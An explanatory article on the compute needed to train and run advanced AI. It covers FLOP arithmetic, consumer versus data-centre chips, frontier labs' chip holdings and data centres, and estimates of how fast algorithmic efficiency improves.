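# How much computing power advanced AI needs: giant data centres, consumer chips and algorithmic efficiency

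## What is compute, and why does training a model need so much more of it than running one?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run an AI system. The word can mean either the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes or the stock of chips that performs them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Of these, only compute requires physical equipment to be manufactured, shipped and connected to power.

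Leading developers train their models in ever larger data centres full of specialised chips. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year. It is therefore unclear whether powerful AI will continue to need such data centres or end up on ordinary computers, and a good deal of AI law and diplomacy depends on the answer.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

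Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. A neural network is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. The model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

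Compute is the arithmetic a computer does, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip that can do 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

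Training sets a model's parameters. It starts with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens of text. At each point, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but mostly just continues the text it is given.

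Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. Developers typically fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software bug, a program or another model scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining. That figure is out of date because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length before they answer. Nobody outside the companies knows the new share with confidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found too little public data on post-training compute to work out how fast it is growing.

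Once training ends, a model's parameters stay fixed. Using the finished model is called inference, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

### Two rules of thumb

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, two approximations cover most of what follows. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- running the model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token;
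- training it takes about 6 × N × D FLOP in total.

The 2 arises because nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the products, so each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token. Training includes this same forward pass, followed by a backward pass through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. At every layer, the program computes how the error depends on the parameters and on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Kaplan and colleagues therefore count the backward pass as twice as much computation as the forward pass. The total is 2N plus 4N, or 6N operations per training token.

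Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Running it takes 2 × (3 × 10^10) = 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^13 FLOP. Training takes about 45 billion times as much.

Almost all of that gap comes from the number of tokens involved. Training takes only three times as much compute per token as running the model, but the model has to go through 15 trillion tokens before it is any good, while a user wants a thousand. The model would have to generate 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would need about 28,000 years to do that.

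Such simple formulas are fairly reliable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the training rule against Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

The rules need care in three situations, one of which is long text. Both formulas leave out the work of relating each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this omitted work equals the 2N part once the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the width of the model's internal vectors. For a model of this size, with vectors perhaps 6,000 numbers wide, that happens at around 70,000 tokens.

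Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because the model must write its attempts, at 2N per token, before the developer can train on any of them, at 6N per token. Attempts that the developer throws away still use compute.

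A second way to estimate the total, which requires no knowledge of the model, is to multiply the number of chips by their peak FLOP/s, the length of the run in seconds and utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language-model training. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

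### Memory and links

Because of those waits, a chip's FLOP/s can be a misleading guide to what it can do. That also depends on how much its memory holds, how fast data moves between memory and the processor (memory bandwidth), and how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips.

A model can run on the chip only if it fits in memory. The 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB when stored at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation, or storing each parameter with fewer bits, reduces this to about 15 GB at four bits. Training needs far more memory because the program also stores pending updates and running averages for each parameter. A common set-up takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 GB for this model.

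Mixture-of-experts models can need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), from the hardware site ServeTheHome, mentions that the site's reviewers run a Qwen3.5 model with roughly 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on an Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory. Per token, it needs little more than half the arithmetic of the dense 30-billion-parameter model. But all 400 billion parameters have to be stored, and even at four bits each they take up about 200 GB.

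Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip generates text. The chip must read every active parameter out of memory for each token, so a token can't take less time than that read, as the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* explains. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, reads 1,792 GB per second, which allows at most about 120 tokens per second with the 15 GB version of the model. Generating 120 tokens takes roughly 7 trillion FLOP, and the card can do 209.5 trillion each second, so about 97% of its 16-bit arithmetic capacity goes unused. Such low use is normal, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of text generation, finds that chips serving few requests at once use 1% or less of their arithmetic capacity.

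Engineers capture this in the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak FLOP/s, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it reads. On the RTX 5090, the compute and bandwidth limits are equal at about 117 FLOP per byte. Generating text for one user with four-bit parameters involves 4 FLOP per byte, far below that level, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

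The remedy is to process many tokens together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to all of them. Training and reading a long prompt both work this way, which is why FLOP/s is the limit for both. A data centre can also do this when it generates text for hundreds of users at once, but a person running a single conversation at home can't. Long texts are a problem even for the data centre, because the chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for each conversation and has to re-read it for every new token. At long lengths, the cache can be about as large as the parameters.

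Links between chips are needed when one chip is too small or too slow for the job. In training, each chip typically works on its own share of the data, then all the chips must combine their parameter updates before the next step. In inference, a model spread over several chips has to pass results between them repeatedly for every token. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the delay before data arrives hinders inference more than the rate at which the links can carry it.

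The table compares the RTX 5090, a gaming card, with Rubin, Nvidia's current data-centre chip. The figures come from Nvidia's architecture document for the card and its specifications for the Rubin rack, except the speed of the card's link, which follows from the PCI Express standard.

| | Rubin GPU (data centre) | RTX 5090 (consumer) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4,000 trillion FLOP/s | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s | 19 |
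| 4-bit arithmetic | 35,000 trillion FLOP/s | 1,676 trillion FLOP/s | 21 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 32 GB | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 11 |
| Link to other chips | 3 TB/s | about 0.13 TB/s | 23 |

Advertised numbers are often higher. The 3,352 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page is a "sparse" figure, which counts operations the chip skips when half of the parameters are zero.

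NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between chips, joins 72 Rubin chips in one rack, with 20.7 TB of memory in total. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink and connects to other chips through PCI Express, the ordinary slot on a motherboard. A full set of 16-bit updates for the 30-billion-parameter model is 60 GB, which takes about a second to send over PCI Express and about 0.04 seconds over NVLink. A training run has to make a transfer like this many thousands of times.

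Some of the gap reflects the age of the RTX 5090, which dates from early 2025. Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre chip of the same generation, had the same 288 GB of memory as Rubin but only 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's (2025) Hot Chips presentation. Rubin raised the data-centre lead in bandwidth from about 4.5-fold to 11-fold, while the consumer flagship did not change. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) reports that NVIDIA confirmed in October that it is still making the card, though supplies are tight. Trade reports collected in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* in late November suggest that its successor may not arrive until 2028.

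### Effective compute

A FLOP used in training today produces more ability than one used a few years ago, because developers have better methods and data. Effective compute is an attempt to combine the FLOP count and these improvements in one measure. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, which is the factor by which better methods and data have cut the compute needed for the same result.

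Suppose this factor has reached 10 since some reference year. The run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP then has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, meaning it produces a model as good as the old methods would have produced with ten times the arithmetic. A developer who wanted only the ability that the old methods achieved with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would now need only 2.7 × 10^23. Using the new methods on four times as many chips for the same length of time would raise effective compute to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, four times that of the original run.

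Effective compute is easier to define than to use. A single multiplier assumes that small and large training runs gain equally from better methods, which Epoch AI itself calls an oversimplification. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to a model's risks than plain training compute, but much harder to measure, so they would still have regulators count plain operations.

### Running and training are separate questions

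Training a powerful AI takes far more hardware than running it, though people often confuse whether a few gaming cards could run one with whether they could train one. At four bits, the 30-billion-parameter model fits on a single RTX 5090 and generates text faster than anyone can read. Training it on that same card, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, would take about a thousand years, even ignoring the 480 GB of memory required. Finishing in 30 days would take about 650 Rubin chips, or about 12,400 RTX 5090s if the links between them could somehow keep up.

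Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can run it without having to train it. A company can train a model in a giant data centre and publish it for anyone to download, or use a large model's outputs to train a small one, a technique known as distillation. An impressive model running on a home computer is therefore evidence of what small hardware can run, but much weaker evidence of what such hardware could have produced.

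Running a model also takes a lot of compute when many people use it. The 28,000 years above were for one copy serving one person. A service with 100 million users who each generate 10,000 tokens a day would reach 45 trillion tokens in 45 days, and after that it would have used more compute to run the model than to train it. A company like that needs a data centre even if each copy of its model would fit on a gaming card.

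## How much compute do the leading developers use, and why do they keep building larger data centres?

Developers usually keep their models' training compute secret, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. Anthropic disclosed some information on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

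Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he accepted that the disclosure would help competitors but thought the subject too important to keep secret. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data, and he wants the law to set a lower compute threshold.

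### Frontier training runs

The disclosure gives a rough ceiling for most Claude models but no totals for individual ones. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed McCandlish's clarification that the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear from reports of the disclosure whether the count includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to train any larger model that Anthropic distilled into a smaller one.

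Outside estimates for other developers are higher. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 25 times the compute used to train most Claude models.

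These numbers may differ because other developers use much larger runs, because Anthropic's largest models are well above the ceiling it gave for the rest, or because the outside estimates are too high for everyone. The last is plausible, since outsiders did overestimate Claude. But each estimate rests on different evidence, so an error about one company doesn't necessarily imply a similar error about another.

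Smaller figures for Claude had been reported before. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, published a note whose author had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but evidently many of them also stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022, is the usual standard for comparison and can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 8,000 H100s would take a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. Renting them for that year would cost about $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

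The leading developers have far more than 8,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

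With 1.2 million chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual capacity, and a dozen such runs would take about 8%. Even if text generation in reinforcement learning lowered average utilisation to 10%, the dozen runs would take only about a third of annual capacity, so most of the compute must be used for something else.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

Anthropic spends more on compute for research and development than for serving customers. Epoch AI calculated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, which includes training, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion. The company estimates that less than a third of this went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).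 OpenAI has many more users, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the rental price used earlier, one run of 10^26 FLOP would account for about 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

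Experiments seem to use the largest share of research compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other research, and a minority on the final training runs of released models. It sees the same pattern at other labs. Before a developer commits to a large run, its researchers test changes to the model's design, the data and the training method on smaller models that nobody outside the company sees, and most of the changes don't help. If each trial takes 1% as much compute as the final run, a thousand trials take ten times as much as the final run.

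Reinforcement learning also used to take little compute and now takes a substantial amount. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use significant compute for distillation, generating synthetic data and teaching models to reason. In a hypothetical example, the 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which needed 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems. At 30,000 tokens per attempt, it writes 1.9 trillion tokens. Writing and training on them takes 8N FLOP per token, or 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which is 17% of the pretraining compute. Going through the problems six times would take slightly more compute than pretraining did.

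Anthropic has published a few figures on how it divides its research compute. In the week of 13–20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track compute allocation, how much of the research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

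These figures cover a single week, and the two categories may overlap. At least 82% went to other things. But 6% is still a lot of hardware at this scale. If research took half of the 1.2 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months.

Serving customers takes most of the remaining compute. OpenAI has around a billion users, and many customers now use models as agents that work on a task for hours. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours produces 1.44 million tokens, equivalent to 1,440 answers of a thousand tokens each. It also uses compute to read files and the results of its actions. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much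 faster than the supply of chips to generate them.

### The largest data centres

Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres using satellite images and permits. It finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table lists some of the record-holders and how long each would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation if it did nothing else.

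| Date | Site | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 29 days |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 10 days |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 4 days |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | 2.7 days |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 19 hours |
| Late 2028 (projected) | Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 5.1 million | 14 hours |

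The Colossus 2 figure was a projection when Epoch AI published it in June, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed the site as the world's largest in November. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and describes a site that is still under construction.

Electricity use is growing more slowly than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site doubles about every ten months. The gap between the two growth rates implies that each watt supports roughly 40% more computing every year. For the New Carlisle data centre, which has computing capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips, Epoch AI estimates power at 1.1 gigawatts and cost at $35 billion.

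A run of 10^26 FLOP doesn't need a site like this. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, and could finish such a run in five or six weeks. Even a 25-megawatt site, which would hold about 16,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, could finish it in six months.

*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies are also looking for facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while their gigawatt projects run behind schedule. Smaller sites suit serving customers, because separate conversations don't need to exchange data and can run in different buildings. Training runs are harder to split, because their chips constantly exchange updates.

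Developers build for several million chips because a large site can run many medium-sized jobs at once and finish each of them sooner. Cutting the wait for a result from a month to three days lets a researcher try ten ideas a month instead of one. Large sites also give developers the option of much larger training runs. Developers expect to need the capacity. According to Downing, Anthropic's filing details about $800 billion in chip contracts.

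Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. For now, a lab can take a larger share and so increase its compute faster than total chip production grows, but at the current pace this can't continue for many more years.

### One efficiency gain, two effects

Leading developers keep building larger data centres despite efficiency gains. If a given model needs a tenth as much compute as before, a developer could manage with a tenth of the chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leading developers don't cut back in this way.

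Their model has two steps. Money buys a number of operations, which depends on the price of hardware, and operations buy performance, which depends on the algorithms. Writing i for the investment, f_h for the first conversion and f_a for the second, performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As both functions improve over time, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Every developer, including the richest, benefits from both.

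The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

At the rental price above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000. The table shows how a series of efficiency gains would affect two developers with these budgets, if both could use the gains and their budgets stayed the same.

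| Efficiency gain | Smaller developer's effective compute | Larger developer's effective compute | FLOP now needed to match the larger developer's original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^23 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Thousandfold | 10^26 | 10^29 | 10^23 |

After the tenfold gain, the smaller developer can train a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP. It still can't match the larger developer's original model, but a third developer with 10^25 FLOP now can. After a thousandfold gain, the smaller developer can match that model too. By then the larger developer has moved on to models that would have taken 10^29 FLOP with the old methods, still a thousand times as much as the smaller developer's would have taken.

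In practice the gap is likely to widen. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than anyone else and can keep their best methods to themselves. If the larger developer in the example also used ten times as many chips by the time of the tenfold gain, its effective compute would reach 10^28 FLOP, and its lead would grow from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

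Being ahead is also worth money. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading and law, where models compete directly and a slightly better model may earn most of the reward. Early leaders can also gain users and economies of scale that outlast their technical advantage. So if a developer used a tenfold efficiency gain to give up nine tenths of its chips, its models would get no better and it would fall behind a competitor that kept its chips.

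The December disclosure only partly fits this argument. Anthropic reached the frontier with training runs that were apparently smaller than some earlier ones elsewhere, so the size of the largest run can't determine who leads. I don't think this is evidence against the performance effect, because reading it that way misunderstands what the compute is for.

Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, and called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If finding better algorithms takes experiments on many chips, a developer can lead because it has more compute in total, even if each final training run is modest. How much this research depends on large data centres is disputed.

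### Flattening returns and fixed dangers

The argument holds only if scaling continues to improve models. In a 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. Applying this to the two developers gives a slightly different picture from the table. If the smaller developer's loss is 1, the larger developer's is 0.71. After both make a tenfold gain, the losses are 0.89 and 0.63. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the difference has shrunk from 0.29 to 0.26, and it keeps shrinking with each further gain.

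Whether that matters depends on how useful a small reduction in loss is, and nobody has a good general answer. Loss is also a poor measure of finished models because, as Kaplan notes, it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Suppose performance on some task stops improving at an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. The larger developer reaches that level after one tenfold gain and the smaller one after four. Once both have reached it, they perform equally well on that task, and a larger training run doesn't improve performance further.

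AI capabilities show little sign of reaching a general ceiling so far. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that capabilities keep rising, but weaker evidence that larger training runs are the cause, because methods and compute both changed over the period.

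A different problem arises when the worry is that models will reach a fixed level of danger. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon once its effective compute reaches 10^26 FLOP. The larger developer trains such a model first, and after a thousandfold gain the smaller developer can train one too. The smaller developer's model is just as dangerous even though the larger developer now has a far more capable one.

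In this case, the lead gives the larger developer time. If its budget is G times the smaller developer's and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the smaller developer needs log G / log r years to reach the point where the larger one started. For a thousandfold gap, that is about six years if efficiency triples each year and three years if it improves tenfold. Cheaper hardware and a growing budget would shorten the wait.

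Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use this time to test their models for dangerous abilities, warn governments, and apply their stronger models to defence. This could work well in computer security, because a stronger model can find and fix flaws before weaker models exploit them. The researchers are more pessimistic about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence and even a far better model might not protect anyone.

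The delay disappears if the larger developer publishes its model's parameters or a thief copies them, because the smaller developer then doesn't need to train its own model.

### Buying ability at run time

Performance has so far depended on training, but a developer can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, which researchers call inference scaling. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or many copies can work on the same problem.

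Running many copies of a model on the same problem can raise the chance that at least one solves it. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With a hundred attempts it is 99.4%. Real attempts are less independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody must also be able to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but there is no such check for a business plan, so generating a hundred plans of which five are good may not be much use if nobody can tell which five.

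Longer reasoning works without a separate checker, because the model can detect an error and go back. The compute needed grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, or faster for very long texts. An answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning needs at least a hundred times as much compute as one that takes 1,000. As customers come to expect such answers, developers need many more chips to serve the same number of users.

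Heavy use also gives developers a reason to keep their models small. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model will generate 450 trillion tokens over its life. Training it takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and running it takes ten times that, for a total of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Now suppose that a model half the size, trained on four times as many tokens, performs about as well. Training it takes twice as much compute, but running it takes half as much, so the total falls to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This incentive may be part of why a company can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute and still train most of its models with under 10^26 FLOP.

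Even when everyone has the same model, whoever has the most chips has an advantage because they can run more copies of it. At 10% utilisation, one H100 could run about 33 copies of the 30-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens per second each. A site the size of Colossus 2 could run about 36 million copies, and a single RTX 5090 about seven. If a dangerous project needs thousands of agents working in parallel for weeks, a person with the model's parameters and one gaming card can't carry it out.

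The gaming card can do more than this comparison suggests, though, if its user is willing to wait. At 120 tokens a second, it generates about 3.5 million tokens in eight hours overnight, enough for a hundred attempts of 30,000 tokens each at one hard problem. A data centre could run the same hundred attempts in parallel in ten minutes.

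## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

How long a smaller developer needs to match an older frontier model depends mostly on the factor by which the training compute for a fixed capability falls each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this factor at roughly 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments losing the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. A thousandfold reduction would take about six years at threefold a year, but about twenty months at sixtyfold.

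This question is hard to answer partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the least compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much further better methods take a leading developer whose compute stays the same. Catch-up progress can be measured with data on enough models, but measuring frontier progress requires estimating something that never happened, such as what a developer in 2020 would have achieved by spending today's budget on 2020's methods. Catching up may be faster than moving ahead, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the goal is reachable.

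### Lines and formulas

The direct method starts from a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each date, the researcher finds the least training compute with which anyone had reached that score, and then fits a line through those points:

log₁₀ F(t) = a − s × t

Here F(t) is the least compute needed for the capability by date t, with t in years, and a and s are fitted constants. The compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s each year.

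*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, makes a simple comparison of two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scores higher. That is an 11-fold reduction, which at the same rate would be about 47-fold over a year. However, the newer model reasons before it answers and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so some of the compute saved in training is used when people run the model.

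The statistical method uses all the models in a dataset, not just the cheapest ones, and fits a formula for capability in terms of compute and date. In its simplest form,

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability on some scale, F is its training compute, and b stands for the quality of its methods and data. The slope k is the amount of capability that comes from making F about 2.7 times larger. Suppose b rises by Δb over a year. A developer can then reach the same C with ln F lower by Δb / k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

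e^(Δb / k)

If k is 0.2 and b rises by 0.3, the factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5.

The direct method needs few assumptions, but each line is usually fitted to only a few models, so one outlier can change its slope a lot. The result also depends on which score the researcher picks. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that the statistical method in effect averages over all possible scores. However, that method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular formula, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

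### Measurements up to 2023

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published the first well-known measurement in 2020. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found a 44-fold reduction over about seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Because they trained the models themselves, they knew how much compute each one used, which is rare in later studies. But their result covers only one task at one fairly low level of accuracy. Epoch AI's own study of image recognition used the statistical method and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

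For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with results on three collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. The measure of capability was prediction loss. They started from a known formula for how loss falls with the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

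L = E + A / (N × e^(n × t))^α + B / (D × e^(d × t))^β

L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other constants come from the fit, including n and d, the yearly growth rates in the value of a parameter and of a token. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(n + d) a year.

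Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. They preferred a version without E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. In that version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year that is usually quoted as threefold. The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The range in the *International AI Safety Report*, which comes from a 2024 study, is similar. A later Epoch AI table, based on updated data, gives almost the same central value but a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

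### What if some labs have better methods?

In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency depends only on the date, which implies that every lab has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that labs' methods differ in quality, and that these differences can distort the result in either direction.

If the labs with the best methods use less data than their rivals because they can win without it, models trained on little data will do surprisingly well in the dataset. The fit will then underestimate the effect of extra data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which makes the estimated rate too high. The estimate will be too low if the labs with the best methods also have the largest datasets.

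Whitfill gives a rough indication of how large the error could be. The exponent β, which describes how fast loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. This rate is an exponent of growth, so if the factor of nine held for the whole estimate, threefold growth a year would shrink to a factor of 3^(1/9), or 13% growth a year.

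Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes but hypothetical differences between labs. With true progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between dataset size and quality of methods raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously.

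Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, conceded the point in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

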